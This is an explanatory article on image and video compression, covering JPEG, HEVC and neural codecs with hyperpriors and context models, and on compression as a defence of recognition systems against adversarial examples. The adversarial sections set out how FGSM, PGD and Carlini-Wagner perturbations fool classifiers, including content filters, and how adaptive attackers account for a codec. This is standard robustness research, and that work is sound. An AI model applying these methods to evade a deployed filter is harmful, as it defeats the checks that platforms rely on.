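# Neural Image and Video Compression and the Defence of Recognition Systems

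## What are codecs and adversarial examples, and where do they meet?

A codec is a pair of programs for storing and sending images or video. The encoder turns the input into a bitstream, a string of bits much shorter than the raw pixel values, and the decoder rebuilds a picture from it. Engineers designed the JPEG codec, the format of most photographs on the web, by hand in the late 1980s. Neural codecs instead use trained neural networks as their main parts. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a recogniser (a model that classifies or detects what a picture shows) gets it wrong.

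The two subjects meet because most pictures pass through a codec before they reach a recogniser, and codecs save space by discarding fine detail, which is where many adversarial alterations lie. Researchers have therefore proposed compression as a defence since 2016.

### From camera to recogniser

A photograph of 12 million pixels takes up 36 megabytes at three bytes per pixel. The camera typically compresses it by about ten to one before saving it, which reduces it to about 3.6 megabytes. When the owner posts the picture on a social media platform, the platform's servers usually shrink and encode it again. A content delivery network, which keeps copies of files close to the people who request them, may do so a third time. A recogniser later receives the picture, perhaps to filter prohibited content, and its operator may put one more codec directly in front of the model as a defence.

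*Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (Evans, Jandu and colleagues, 2026) points out that platforms, messaging services, delivery networks and small devices at the edge of a network almost always compress images before storing them, sending them or running a model on them. Most research on adversarial robustness nevertheless assumes that the model works on uncompressed pixels. An attacker could alter an image before or after any of these compression steps, and the codec's effect depends on where the attacker does so.

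### What a codec can remove

Lossless coding, which PNG uses, returns every pixel value exactly and saves about half the space on an ordinary colour photograph. Lossy coding saves far more space but returns only an approximation of the image. The JPEG standard (CCITT, 1992) includes both lossless and lossy processes, but in everyday use "JPEG" means the lossy kind.

Codecs compress images and video by exploiting redundancy, and Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2019) distinguish several kinds in *Image and Video Compression with Neural Networks*. Spatial redundancy is the similarity between neighbouring pixels. For example, most of a blue sky can be predicted from a small piece of it. Temporal redundancy is the similarity between one video frame and the next, and it is the largest source of savings in video. Statistical redundancy arises because some values occur much more often than others, so a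 coder can use fewer bits overall by giving common values short codes and rare values long ones.

A codec can exploit all three without losing information. Ma and colleagues also list visual redundancy, the detail that people barely notice, but removing it does lose information. This removal accounts for most of the gap between two to one and ten to one. Compression as a defence also depends on it, because a codec that discards detail people barely notice may also discard a perturbation they cannot notice.

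### JPEG step by step

The encoder first converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels. It usually lowers the resolution of the colour channels, because the eye sees less detail in colour than in brightness. It then cuts each channel into 8×8-pixel blocks and subtracts 128 from every value to centre the range on zero.

Each block then goes through the discrete cosine transform (DCT):

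F(u,v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σₓ Σᵧ f(x,y) cos[(2x+1)uπ/16] cos[(2y+1)vπ/16]

Here f(x,y) is the pixel value at position (x,y), u and v run from 0 to 7, and C is 1/√2 for index 0 and 1 otherwise. Each of the 64 resulting coefficients measures how strongly the block contains one fixed wave pattern. The coefficient at (0,0), called the DC coefficient, represents the block's average brightness, and the one at (7,7) represents the finest texture an 8×8 block can hold. At this stage, the inverse transform would still recover the pixels, apart from tiny arithmetic errors.

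The loss comes in the next step. The encoder divides each coefficient by the matching entry of an 8×8 quantisation table and rounds to the nearest whole number:

F_Q(u,v) = round( F(u,v) / Q(u,v) )

A larger entry in the table means coarser rounding. CCITT left the choice of table to the application, but the usual tables have small entries for broad patterns and large ones for fine texture, where people are less sensitive to error. The "quality" slider in photo software scales the table.

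For example, in one 8×8 brightness block from a real photograph, the DC coefficient is 235.6 and its table entry is 16, so the encoder stores 15. The coefficient for the finest texture has a magnitude of 0.4 and a table entry of 99, so it becomes 0. Another 57 coefficients also become 0, leaving only six of the 64 nonzero.

Entropy coding then compresses the result without further loss. The encoder replaces the DC value with its difference from the previous block's DC value. It reads the remaining 63 numbers in a zigzag from coarse to fine, which groups the zeros together. It then writes run lengths and values in Huffman codes, which are shorter for more frequent symbols. The block takes 31 bits, compared with 512 for the raw pixels.

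The decoder runs these steps backwards. It multiplies the stored 15 by 16 to get 240. The true value was 235.6, and no later step can recover it. After the inverse transform, the block looks much like the original, but its top left pixel has changed from 139 to 144. At stronger compression settings, such errors produce visible seams between blocks and ripples around sharp edges, known as compression artefacts.

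### Video

Most video standards combine prediction with a transform, a design called hybrid coding. The encoder works through a frame block by block and first predicts each block from material it has already coded. In intra prediction, it extends neighbouring pixels from the same frame into the block. HEVC, the video standard that Ma and colleagues used as their reference in 2019, offers 33 directions for this, plus a flat mode and a smoothly graded one. In inter prediction, the encoder searches previously coded frames for the patch that most resembles the block and records the displacement, called the motion vector.

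The residual is the difference between the block and the prediction. If the prediction is good, the residual is close to zero everywhere and takes few bits to store. The encoder transforms, rounds and entropy-codes the residual much as JPEG does with pixels. The encoder has to predict from the decoded, slightly damaged pixels because the decoder will have only those, so every encoder contains a copy of the decoder.

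HEVC adds two loop filters. A deblocking filter smooths the seams between blocks, and sample adaptive offset then corrects remaining errors by adding small offsets to the pixel values. Both are part of the prediction loop because later frames are predicted from the filtered ones. An error in one frame can therefore spread to the frames that follow.

Neural codecs keep the order of transform, rounding and entropy coding, but learn the transform and the statistics from data.

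### Adversarial examples

Write x for an image, as a list of pixel values, and δ for a change to it. The altered image is

x' = x + δ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

The altered image x' is an adversarial example if the recogniser labelled x correctly but labels x' wrongly, while a person would give both the same label. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) includes the last condition in its formal definition by treating the human as a second classifier whose answer must not change. The perturbation budget ε limits how much each pixel may change. With ε = 4/255, on a scale where 255 is full brightness, a pixel of value 100 may take any value from 96 to 104.

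That is very little, since rounding alone moved one pixel by 5 in the JPEG block above. But δ, unlike the rounding error, is chosen to mislead the network. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, the 2014 paper that introduced the simplest of the attacks below, hypothesises that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, so many small changes that push the output in the same harmful direction add up. A common input size for classifiers is 224×224 pixels in three colours, which gives an attacker about 150,000 values to change.

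An attacker needs the gradient of the loss to know which way to change each pixel value. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how wrong a model with parameters θ is about image x with true label y, and its gradient shows whether raising each pixel value would increase or decrease the loss.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses that gradient once: x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)). It changes every pixel value by ε, the most allowed, in whichever direction increases the loss. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the best-known result, in which a classifier labels a panda as a gibbon after a change too small to see.

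Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α, recomputes the gradient after each, and moves the image back within the budget whenever a step takes it outside. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They therefore conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. PGD remains the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

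Carlini and Wagner's attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), instead fixes the wrong label that the attacker wants and searches for the smallest change that produces it. Its three versions measure the change by the number of altered pixels (L₀), Euclidean distance (L₂) or the largest change to any value (L∞, the measure used for ε above). In one extreme case, the attack fooled an ImageNet classifier by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

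### Measuring robustness, and what the attacker knows

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that a recogniser labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under a given attack with a given budget, and the figure means little unless both are stated. In tests by Evans and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, a standard network had a clean accuracy of 94.98%. Its accuracy fell to 18.72% under FGSM with ε = 0.06 (about 15/255) and to zero under PGD with the same budget.

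Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, because a better attack can lower it. Carlini and Wagner showed this with defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their own attacks succeeded against it every time. A defence can also reduce accuracy on clean images, since a codec that blurs away the perturbation may also blur away detail that the recogniser needs.

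The result depends just as much on what the attacker knows. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, study a pipeline in which a codec compresses and rebuilds each image before a classifier labels it, and they define three levels:

- A black-box attacker does not know that the codec is there.
- A grey-box attacker knows about it and can run images through it, but cannot compute gradients through it.
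- A white-box attacker has full access to the codec and can compute gradients through codec and classifier together.

These levels describe how much the attacker knows about the defence. Elsewhere, "black-box" often means that the attacker cannot see inside the recogniser, but Räber and colleagues' black-box attacker may have full access to the classifier's gradients and lack only the knowledge that a codec precedes it. Black-box results are therefore easy to over-interpret, because the attacker optimised δ without accounting for the codec. An attacker at either of the other levels can tailor the attack to the codec, which researchers call an adaptive attack.

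It also matters whether the attacker alters the photograph before or after compression. Let C denote encoding followed by decoding. If the attacker alters the photograph before compression, the recogniser receives C(x + δ), and the codec may discard part of δ along with other fine detail. Nearly all work on compression as a defence assumes this order. If the attacker alters the photograph after the platform compresses it, the recogniser receives C(x) + η, where η is the new perturbation, which reaches the model without passing through a codec. Evans and colleagues study this second order. The photograph in the example went through up to four compressions, so an alteration made partway through would come after some of them and before the others.

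The first question this raises is when compression protects a recogniser, and how much the answer changes once the attacker knows about the codec. The second is when compression, or the trace it leaves in the picture, helps the attacker.

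## How does a neural codec trade bits against fidelity?

Engineers usually set JPEG's transform, rounding steps and code tables separately. In a neural codec, training adjusts the corresponding parts together to minimise a weighted sum of the bits used and the error in the rebuilt picture.

### Encoding and decoding one image

Encoding begins with the analysis transform, a neural network f that turns the image x into an array of numbers called the latent, y = f(x). Ballé, Laparra and Simoncelli (2016), in *End-to-end Optimized Image Compression*, built f from three stages. Each stage slides a bank of small filters over its input, keeps the outputs at only some positions and rescales them. A greyscale photograph of 768×512 pixels becomes 128 channels of 48×32 values, half as many numbers as pixels.

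The encoder then rounds every value in y to the nearest whole number, giving ŷ = round(y), and an entropy coder writes ŷ as a bitstream. The entropy coder uses an entropy model, which assigns a probability p(ŷ) to each possible ŷ. The decoder contains the same entropy model, so it recovers ŷ exactly. A second network, the synthesis transform g, turns ŷ into the reconstruction x̂ = g(ŷ).

A neural codec can lose detail in its networks as well as in the rounding, because its synthesis transform, unlike JPEG's inverse transform, only approximates the inverse of f. It rounds everything in steps of 1, rather than using a table of step sizes, and controls precision through the scale of the latent. *Channel-wise Autoregressive Entropy Models for Learned Image Compression* (Minnen and Singh, 2020) compares a channel that can only hold −1, 0 and 1 with one that runs from −100 to 100 and is divided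 by 100 in the next layer. After the division, the second channel covers the same range in steps of 0.01, but it usually takes more bits.

A codec can also learn to leave some channels unused. Minnen, Ballé and Toderici (2018), in *Joint Autoregressive and Hierarchical Priors for Learned Image Compression*, found that their networks learned to give some channels the same value every time. The entropy model assigned that value a probability of 1, so those channels took no bits. The number of values in the latent is therefore a poor predictor of file size.

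### What divisive normalisation does

The rescaling step in the 2016 codec is called divisive normalisation. Write wᵢ for the output of filter i at one position in the image. The network replaces it with

uᵢ = wᵢ / √(βᵢ + Σⱼ γᵢⱼ wⱼ²)

where j runs over all the filters at that position, and training sets the constants β and γ. Suppose there are two filters with outputs 3 and 4, and all the constants are 1. The normalised outputs are 0.59 and 0.78. If the same pattern appears at ten times the contrast, the filters give 30 and 40, but the normalised outputs hardly move, to 0.60 and 0.80.

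This helps because filter outputs in photographs tend to rise and fall together. Many are large at a sharp edge, and most are close to zero in a clear sky. Dividing each output by the activity around it removes much of this dependence, so the entropy model can treat the values as closer to independent. Ballé and colleagues took the operation from models of neurons in the visual system. Their decoder approximately reverses it by multiplying by a similar factor with its own trained constants. In preliminary tests, simpler nonlinear functions gave similar pictures, but rectified linear units, which set negative values to zero, generally needed many more parameters or stages to perform as well.

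### How probabilities become bits

An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a value that the entropy model assigns probability p. A value with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, and one with probability 1/64 takes 6. Arithmetic coding, which most neural codecs use, comes very close to the sum of these ideal lengths over a whole image. It can use a small fraction of a bit for a value that is almost certain, whereas JPEG's Huffman codes need at least one whole bit per symbol.

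The rate is the average of this cost over many images:

R = E[−log₂ p(ŷ)]

The rate R depends on both the true frequencies of the values and the model's probabilities. Suppose a latent value is 0 half of the time, and 1 or −1 a quarter of the time each. A model with exactly those probabilities needs 0.5×1 + 0.25×2 + 0.25×2 = 1.5 bits on average. If the model swaps the probabilities of 0 and 1, the average rises to 1.75 bits for the same data. *Variational image compression with a scale hyperprior* (Ballé, Minnen and colleagues, 2018) describes R as the cross entropy between the true distribution and the model, which is smallest when the two are identical. Training can therefore lower the rate by making the latent more predictable or by improving the entropy model's predictions.

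### The rate-distortion loss

Fewer bits generally mean more error, so no codec can minimise both at once. One could fix a bit budget and ask for the smallest error within it. The usual method instead puts a price on error and minimises the total:

L = R + λD = E[−log₂ p(round(f(x)))] + λ · E[d(x, g(round(f(x))))]

Here d measures the distance between the original and the reconstruction, often as mean squared error, and D is its average. The weight λ determines how many extra bits are worth using to reduce the error by one unit.

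A codec might code the same picture in two ways. Coding A uses 0.5 bits per pixel and has a mean squared error of 40 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. Coding B uses 0.8 bits per pixel and has an error of 20. If λ is the weight given to error, their losses are 0.5 + 40λ and 0.8 + 20λ, which are equal when λ = 0.015. At λ = 0.01, A has the lower loss, 0.9 against 1.0. At λ = 0.02, B has the lower loss, 1.2 against 1.3. An adversarial perturbation with a budget of 4/255 has a mean squared error of at most 16, which is less than the error of either coding.

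Researchers often report the error as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 10 log₁₀(255²/D) decibels, where higher is better. Coding A has a PSNR of 32.1 dB and coding B has one of 35.1 dB. Halving the squared error always adds about 3 dB.

A rate-distortion curve plots the lowest achievable error, on the vertical axis, against the number of bits. Each λ corresponds to the point on the curve where the slope is −1/λ. In the example, moving from A to B lowers the error by 20 for 0.3 bits, a slope of about −67, or −1/0.015. A larger λ gives a point with more bits and less error. To draw a full curve, Ballé and colleagues trained a separate model for each of eight values of λ.

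The value of λ means little by itself because it depends on the units of error, and because the literature has two opposite conventions for which term it multiplies. *The Bjøntegaard Bible* (Herglotz, Och and colleagues, 2023) gives the form usual in video coding, J = D + λR, where λ multiplies the rate and a large value produces a small file.

The choice of distortion measure d matters as much as the choice of λ. In their 2018 experiments, Ballé and colleagues trained some models for squared error and others for MS-SSIM, a measure of structural similarity designed to follow human contrast perception. On a photograph of an aeroplane, at about 0.19 bits per pixel, the squared-error model reached a PSNR of 32.3 dB and the MS-SSIM model 28.0 dB. The MS-SSIM model scored higher on MS-SSIM, at 0.980 against 0.971. It kept more detail in the grass but lost detail in the lettering on the aircraft.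 Both measures compare a reconstruction with its original, and neither directly measures realism, so training for realism requires a further term in the loss.

### Training through the rounding step

Training changes each weight in the direction that reduces the loss, and it needs gradients to find that direction. Suppose a latent value is 2.30 and a small change to the encoder would raise it to 2.31. Both round to 2, so neither the bitstream nor the picture changes, and the gradient is zero. The result changes only at a boundary such as 2.5, where it jumps, so the gradient does not exist there. The decoder can still learn, but the analysis transform gets no gradient it can learn from.

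Ballé and colleagues avoided this in the 2016 codec by adding random noise instead of rounding during training. They replaced ŷ with ỹ = y + u, where u is drawn uniformly from −½ to ½. A small change in y produces an equal change in ỹ, so gradients pass through.

The noise has the same width as a rounding step for a reason. The probability that y rounds to a whole number n is

P(ŷ = n) = ∫ p_y(t) dt, with t from n − ½ to n + ½

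Here p_y is the probability density of y. Adding uniform noise of width 1 averages that density over this interval, so the density of ỹ at n equals P(ŷ = n). The entropy model can therefore fit a smooth curve to the noisy values, and the curve's values at whole numbers give their probabilities. The noise has roughly the same average size as the rounding error, so it can also replace rounding in the distortion term.

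Ballé and colleagues checked the approximation on 2,169 images. The noisy distortion was close to the real one, with little bias. The noisy rate was somewhat too high under coarse quantisation, but this bias disappeared as quantisation became finer. After training, the codec uses ordinary rounding.

Another method is the straight-through gradient, which rounds values in the forward pass but computes gradients as if rounding had changed nothing. Minnen and Singh got their best results by training the entropy model on noisy values and giving the synthesis transform rounded ones. In one version of their codec, this saved more than 15% of the bits at the lowest bitrates but helped little at high quality. Using rounded values for both gave worse results than using noisy values for both.

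A white-box attacker who wants gradients through a codec faces the same problem and can use the same substitutes. Ballé and colleagues also suggested that training classifiers with this kind of noise might protect them from adversarial perturbations, but they did not test the idea.

With squared error as the distortion, the noisy loss has the same form as the loss of a variational autoencoder, a type of generative model. But a generative model is usually meant to explain the data as fully as possible, which pushes λ upwards, while a codec has to work well at whatever λ its designer chooses.

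On one 752×376 photograph, the 2016 codec produced a smaller file than JPEG (3,986 bytes compared with 4,283) and a higher brightness PSNR (27.0 dB compared with 24.9 dB). JPEG showed blocks and ripples because coarse rounding exposes the wave patterns it builds a picture from. The neural codec removed fine texture, often completely, but kept contours smooth and many edges sharp. Ballé, Laparra and Simoncelli had introduced the general framework earlier that year in *End-to-end optimization of nonlinear transform codes for perceptual quality* (2016), using a measure of perceived error instead of squared error.

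### Building a better entropy model

The 2016 codec used a factorised prior, the simplest useful entropy model. Each channel has its own probability curve, learned in training and then used at every position in every image. The model exploits only the statistical redundancy within each channel. Because it treats each value as independent of the rest, the decoder can process all the values at once and needs no extra network.

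Latent values are statistically dependent. In 2018, Ballé and colleagues plotted the latent of a photograph and found that the nonzero values clustered around edges and in textured areas. With a factorised prior, a zero in the middle of a blank wall takes as many bits to encode as a zero among leaves, although the first is far easier to predict.

#### The scale hyperprior

A codec can send a short description of where the latent varies strongly. The entropy model treats each latent value as a draw from a bell curve centred on zero, with its own standard deviation σᵢ. The probability of a whole number is the area under the curve within half a unit of that number.

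For example, if σ is 0.25 at some point in a clear sky, a 0 has a probability of 0.95 and takes 0.07 bits to encode. In a hedge, where σ might be 5, a 0 takes 3.7 bits, but a 4 takes only 4.1. If the model had predicted σ = 1 in the hedge, that 4 would have taken 12.1 bits.

The decoder needs the same standard deviations before it can read the latent, so the encoder sends them in compressed form:

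1. A small network summarises y in a much smaller array z, which the encoder rounds to ẑ.
2. The encoder writes ẑ to the bitstream, using a factorised prior.
3. Another small network computes all the values of σ from ẑ.
4. The encoder uses them to write ŷ.

The decoder reads ẑ, runs the same network to obtain σ, reads ŷ, and rebuilds the picture. ẑ is side information, and the model that supplies it is called a scale hyperprior. Older codecs send side information too. HEVC streams, for instance, include a description of how the picture is divided into blocks, but HEVC's designers had to specify the form of that description by hand.

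Since ẑ also takes up space, the loss becomes

L = E[−log₂ p(ŷ | ẑ)] + E[−log₂ p(ẑ)] + λD

The codec thus learns during training how detailed the side information should be. In the experiments, the side information took up far less than 0.1 bits per pixel even at the highest bitrates, and it saved more bits than it used. The extra decoding work is small because both networks process all positions in parallel.

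#### Context from neighbouring values

A hyperprior removes redundancy in the strength of the latent values, but the values remain partly predictable from one another. Minnen and colleagues added a context model, which predicts each value from 12 already decoded values above and to the left, within a 5×5 window. A small network combines this context with the hyperprior to predict a mean as well as a standard deviation for the next value. If the prediction is good, the real value lies close to the mean and takes few bits to encode.

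The combined model produced files 15.8% smaller on average than those of the best earlier neural codec, and 8.4% smaller than those of BPG, a still-image format based on HEVC. Context alone performed slightly worse than a hyperprior alone, and each captures something the other misses. Widening the window to 7×7 did not help.

The disadvantage is slow decoding. The encoder knows the whole latent and can compute every prediction at once, but the decoder has to finish one position before it can predict the next. He, Zheng and colleagues (2021) measured the effect on a graphics processor in *Checkerboard Context Model for Efficient Learned Image Compression*. Photographs of 768×512 pixels took 26 milliseconds to decode with a scale hyperprior and 1,324 with serial context. Predicting the probabilities one position at a time, over 48×32 positions, took 1,302 of the 1,324 milliseconds.

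They then trained one model that could accept any pattern of neighbours, to find out which were worth waiting for. Compared with the same model without context, using the 12 positions above and to the left saved 11.9% of the bits, while using the four adjacent positions, one on each side, saved 15.7%. A decoder can't use all four everywhere, because each of two adjacent values would have to be decoded before the other, but it can use them for half of the positions.

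He and colleagues therefore divided the latent into black and white squares, like a chessboard. The decoder first recovers all the black squares using only the hyperprior, then all the white squares using the black neighbours on every side as context. The black squares need more bits because they have no such context, but the white squares save enough bits to make up for most of the loss. Decoding took 30 milliseconds, and compression was only slightly worse than with serial context.

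#### Context across channels and levels

Minnen and Singh took their context from other channels instead of neighbouring positions. Their codec splits the latent's channels into ten slices and predicts each slice from the hyperprior and all earlier slices. This removes redundancy between channels at the same position. The decoder needs ten steps for a picture of any size and processes all positions in parallel within each step. More slices save more bits, but with diminishing returns.

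The codec also uses the earlier slices and the hyperprior to estimate the rounding error, and adds that estimate to the latent. This improved the ten-slice model's compression by more than 6% at low bitrates but made it slightly worse at the highest bitrates.

Minnen and Singh found these gains somewhat surprising. An ideal analysis transform would leave no dependence between channels once the hyperprior was known, so context across channels would save no bits. They suspected that their networks were too simple to achieve this, or that training had failed to find the best solution. Ballé and colleagues had already suggested instead that a latent with some remaining dependence might be the best compromise, because the loss includes error as well as rate.

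Hierarchical context, the most recent of these designs, extends the hyperprior's principle to more levels. The codec divides the latent into several levels or stages and decodes them in order, using earlier ones to predict later ones. This can capture both local and long-range relationships. Lu, Shi and Ma (2026) review these designs in *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* and report the largest bitrate savings for two hierarchical codecs. The two need about 980,000 and 1.26 million multiplications per pixel, compared with 209,000 for the scale hyperprior, though part of the increase comes from larger transforms. Because later levels depend on earlier ones, losing early data in transmission can damage everything that follows.

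All learned entropy models that compute probabilities during decoding require the decoder to obtain exactly the same probabilities as the encoder. Lu and colleagues explain that tiny differences in arithmetic between two devices can change the probability tables and make the decoder misread the rest of the stream. Such differences usually have little effect on a classifier, since they only shift its scores slightly. Codec designers can prevent these decoding errors by using integer arithmetic to calculate the probabilities.

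### One model for several bitrates

A JPEG user can change the file size with a slider, but early neural codecs needed a separately trained model for each setting. Lu and colleagues describe four main ways to cover a range of bitrates with one model.

The oldest way to offer several quality levels is to encode an image repeatedly, with each pass adding what the previous passes missed. High quality then takes many passes. Another method arranges the latent in order of detail so that the encoder can send only part of it, but this may leave few quality levels to choose from.

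Newer codecs more often adjust the latent or the features inside the networks. In adaptive quantisation, the encoder divides the latent by a chosen step and rounds the result, and the decoder multiplies it by the same step. With a step of 4, a value of 7.4 becomes 1.85, rounds to 2 and returns as 8. Values between −20 and 20 then have 11 possible results instead of 41, so they take fewer bits but contain more error. Feature modulation gives the networks λ or a quality setting as an extra input, which rescales their internal values. Training covers many values of λ, and the user chooses one later.

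Both methods keep computation almost constant across bitrates. They can vary the quality within a picture, for instance to preserve a face better than the background. But they work only over the range in which the entropy model's probabilities remain accurate. A step much coarser than any used in training produces values that the model predicts badly.

Some applications also need a progressive codec, in which the beginning of a file gives a rough picture and later bits refine it. A sender can stop at any point without encoding the image again. This requirement restricts how the codec can arrange its information, and may make it compress worse than a model trained for a single bitrate.

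The same setting produces different file sizes for different images, because a picture of a busy street needs more bits than one of a plain wall. JPEG AI, a standard for neural image coding, encodes an image several times and searches for the setting that comes closest to the target size. Other systems predict the setting from the image, which is faster but can miss the target on unfamiliar material.

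### Comparing codecs with BD-rate

Two codecs rarely produce pictures of the same quality, so comparing one file from each can mislead. Researchers usually compare them using the Bjøntegaard delta rate, or BD-rate, which Gisle Bjøntegaard proposed in 2001. It is the average percentage difference in bitrate, at equal quality, between a codec and a reference called the anchor. A BD-rate of −20% means the codec needs, on average, 20% fewer bits than the anchor for the same quality.

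To calculate it, researchers run both codecs at several settings, often four, and plot the logarithm of the bitrate against the quality, usually PSNR. They fit a smooth curve through each set of points. They then average the gap between the curves over the range of quality that both codecs cover and convert the result back to a percentage:

BD-rate = 10^m − 1, where m = 1/(Q₂ − Q₁) · ∫ [log₁₀ R_codec(Q) − log₁₀ R_anchor(Q)] dQ

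The integral runs from Q₁ to Q₂, the ends of the shared range. The logarithm stops high bitrates from dominating the average. It also means that only the ratio of the two bitrates matters, so the result is the same in bits, bits per pixel or any other unit, as *C3* (2023) notes.

BD-rates are ratios, so comparing two codecs requires division rather than subtraction. Lu and colleagues list the factorised-prior codec at +67.8% and the scale hyperprior at +30.1%. The hyperprior therefore needs 1.301/1.678 of the older codec's bits, a saving of about 22% rather than 38%, provided that both figures cover the same range of quality.

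An average can also hide large variation. A codec that needs twice the anchor's bits over the lower half of the quality range and half the anchor's bits over the upper half has a BD-rate of zero. Minnen and Singh reported an average saving of 13.9% over BPG, but the saving was 10% at high quality and 25% at the lowest. Averages over many videos have the same problem. *Constructing Per-Shot Bitrate Ladders using Visual Information Fidelity* (2024) warns that even the mean and standard deviation of the BD-rate are not enough to compare two methods.

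The BD-rate also depends on the anchor and the test images. On the Kodak collection, a standard set of test photographs, Minnen and Singh's codec saved 13.9% against BPG but 6.7% against an earlier neural codec with serial context. On the larger images of the Tecnick collection, it saved 11.4% against the same neural codec. Lu and colleagues caution that the anchor's version and the handling of colour also affect BD-rates, and advise against treating their own table as an exact ranking.

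The BD-rate calculation itself adds some error. Herglotz and colleagues encoded material at extra settings to see how well the fitted curves matched the real ones. The average error was below 0.5 percentage points in ordinary comparisons of bitrate and PSNR, but it reached 5 points in less standard cases, including comparisons between different codecs. Using more settings could halve the error. Many easily available programs fit the curves with a polynomial method that can become unstable, and *Beyond Bjøntegaard* (2022) proposes replacing it with Akima interpolation. The error also grows when the curves share only a small range. In *Learned Wavelet Video Coding using Motion Compensated Temporal Filtering* (2023), one neural video codec's curve overlapped with only 14% to 29% of the HEVC anchor's bitrate range. Herglotz and colleagues recommend plotting the difference between the curves as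 well as reporting the average, and they advise against drawing conclusions from BD-rates smaller than the likely error.

BD-rate also doesn't measure computing time, and counting operations only partly fixes this. In the table by Lu and colleagues, adding serial context to a hyperprior raises the number of multiplications per pixel from 209,000 to 225,000, or about 8%. But He and colleagues found that adding serial context made decoding fifty times slower, because the operations had to run one after another.

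The result also depends on the measure of quality. In the 2018 tests by Ballé and colleagues, BPG did well by PSNR but poorly by MS-SSIM. A BD-rate based on PSNR does not directly measure whether a recogniser will still label the reconstructed pictures correctly, so researchers who compress pictures for object detection can use detection accuracy instead.

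## Which approaches did the 2019 review by Ma and colleagues describe, and which prevailed?

When Ma and colleagues reviewed the field in 2019, the codecs of Ballé, Minnen and their colleagues were one design among several. The review divides neural codecs for still images into five families by type of network. For video, it mainly covers small networks inside HEVC, since few people had yet built a whole video codec from neural networks.

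### Five families of image codec

The oldest family uses multilayer perceptrons, networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. In 1988, Chua and Lin combined the transform, rounding and binary coding into a single optimisation problem and used a network to solve it. Other researchers built networks with fewer units in the middle than at either end. The image passes through this narrow middle layer, so the layer's outputs can serve as the compressed version.

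Sonehara and colleagues cut images into blocks and trained several small networks on them in parallel. Each network specialized in the textures it was trained on, and quality on images outside the training set fell by up to 10 dB, a tenfold increase in squared error. Sicuranza and colleagues reduced the loss to about 1 dB by feeding all the blocks to one small network. But the number of units in the middle layer still determined the compression ratio, so a different file size required a different network.

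Perceptrons could also predict pixels. One with 30 hidden units predicted each pixel from three of its neighbours, and its prediction errors had an entropy of 3.9 bits per pixel, compared with 4.7 for a linear predictor.

Random neural networks, which date from 1989, exchange positive and negative spikes at random times instead of passing on continuous values. Cramer and colleagues ran several of these networks, each with its own compression level, on every block and chose between them by the quality of the results. Training was laborious because each new example required solving a set of linear equations and an equally large set of nonlinear ones.

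The third family is the convolutional codecs. Ma and colleagues report that the 2016 codec by Ballé and colleagues beat JPEG 2000, the wavelet-based successor to JPEG, on both PSNR and MS-SSIM. They also report that the hyperprior brought neural codecs about level with HEVC's still-image coding, and that the context model of Minnen and colleagues put them ahead. They caution that this context model is hard to run in parallel.

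Recurrent codecs, the fourth family, refine an image in passes. In the design by Toderici and colleagues, an encoder network and a "binariser" turn an image patch into a few bits, and a decoder network rebuilds the patch. The codec then subtracts the result from the original and sends the difference through the same networks. Each pass adds bits and detail, and the networks carry a memory from one pass to the next. A single model can therefore produce many file sizes, but a high-quality image takes many passes. Compression was also weak. A later version by Minnen and colleagues, which predicted each tile of the image from its neighbours, beat JPEG but not JPEG 2000.

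The last family trains the codec alongside a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell reconstructions from real photographs. The codec learns to produce pictures that the discriminator classifies as real. This adversarial training is unrelated to adversarial perturbations. Rippel and Bourdev built the best-known example in 2017. At equal MS-SSIM, JPEG and JPEG 2000 files were 2.5 times as large as theirs, and BPG files were 1.7 times as large. Their codec ran in real time on a graphics processor but did poorly on PSNR. Enlarging pictures from such codecs reveals textures that differ from the original. Ma and colleagues judged that adversarial codecs had so far succeeded only on narrow subjects such as faces.

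### Neural networks inside HEVC

For video, most researchers kept HEVC and replaced one part of it with a neural network. They measured the gain against HM, the reference software for HEVC. The table gives average results from the review, with decoding time as a multiple of the unmodified decoder's.

| Network | What it replaces or adds | Bits saved | Decoding time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPFCN, full version | Intra prediction | 3.0% | 289× |
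| IPFCN, light version | Intra prediction | 2.5% | 11× |
| Network that blends two predictions | Inter prediction | 2.7% | 43× |
| Virtual reference frame | Inter prediction | 4.6% | 44× |
| Multi-model loop filter | Loop filtering | 4.1–6.0% | 150× |
| The same filter, on top of a stronger HM | Loop filtering | 2.9–3.7% | 128× |

IPFCN uses a fully connected network to predict a block from several rows and columns of decoded pixels around it, whereas HEVC uses only the nearest row and column. The encoder chooses between the network and HEVC's 35 built-in modes. On 4K video, this reduced the bitrate by 4.4%. Pfaff and colleagues later tested a simplified network in JEM, the experimental software that came between HEVC and its successor. It needed much less computation, reducing the bitrate by about 2.3% while lengthening decoding by only 38%.

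The virtual reference frame is an extra picture that a network generates from the two nearest decoded frames. The encoder can copy a block from the same position in this picture without sending a motion vector. Another method used networks to estimate the values between the pixels of a reference frame, since objects rarely move by a whole number of pixels. It saved between 1.3% and 3.9%, depending on the configuration, but needed up to 120 separately trained networks.

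Fewer researchers had worked on quantisation and entropy coding. Alam and colleagues trained a tiny network of 894 parameters to predict how much distortion viewers would notice in each part of a frame, and used its output to set the rounding steps. This saved 11% of the bits at equal structural similarity. Song and colleagues used a network to predict which intra mode the encoder would choose, which saved about 9% of the bits used to signal modes for 8×8 blocks. Those bits are a small part of the file, and hardly anyone had tried to predict the transform coefficients, which take up most of it.

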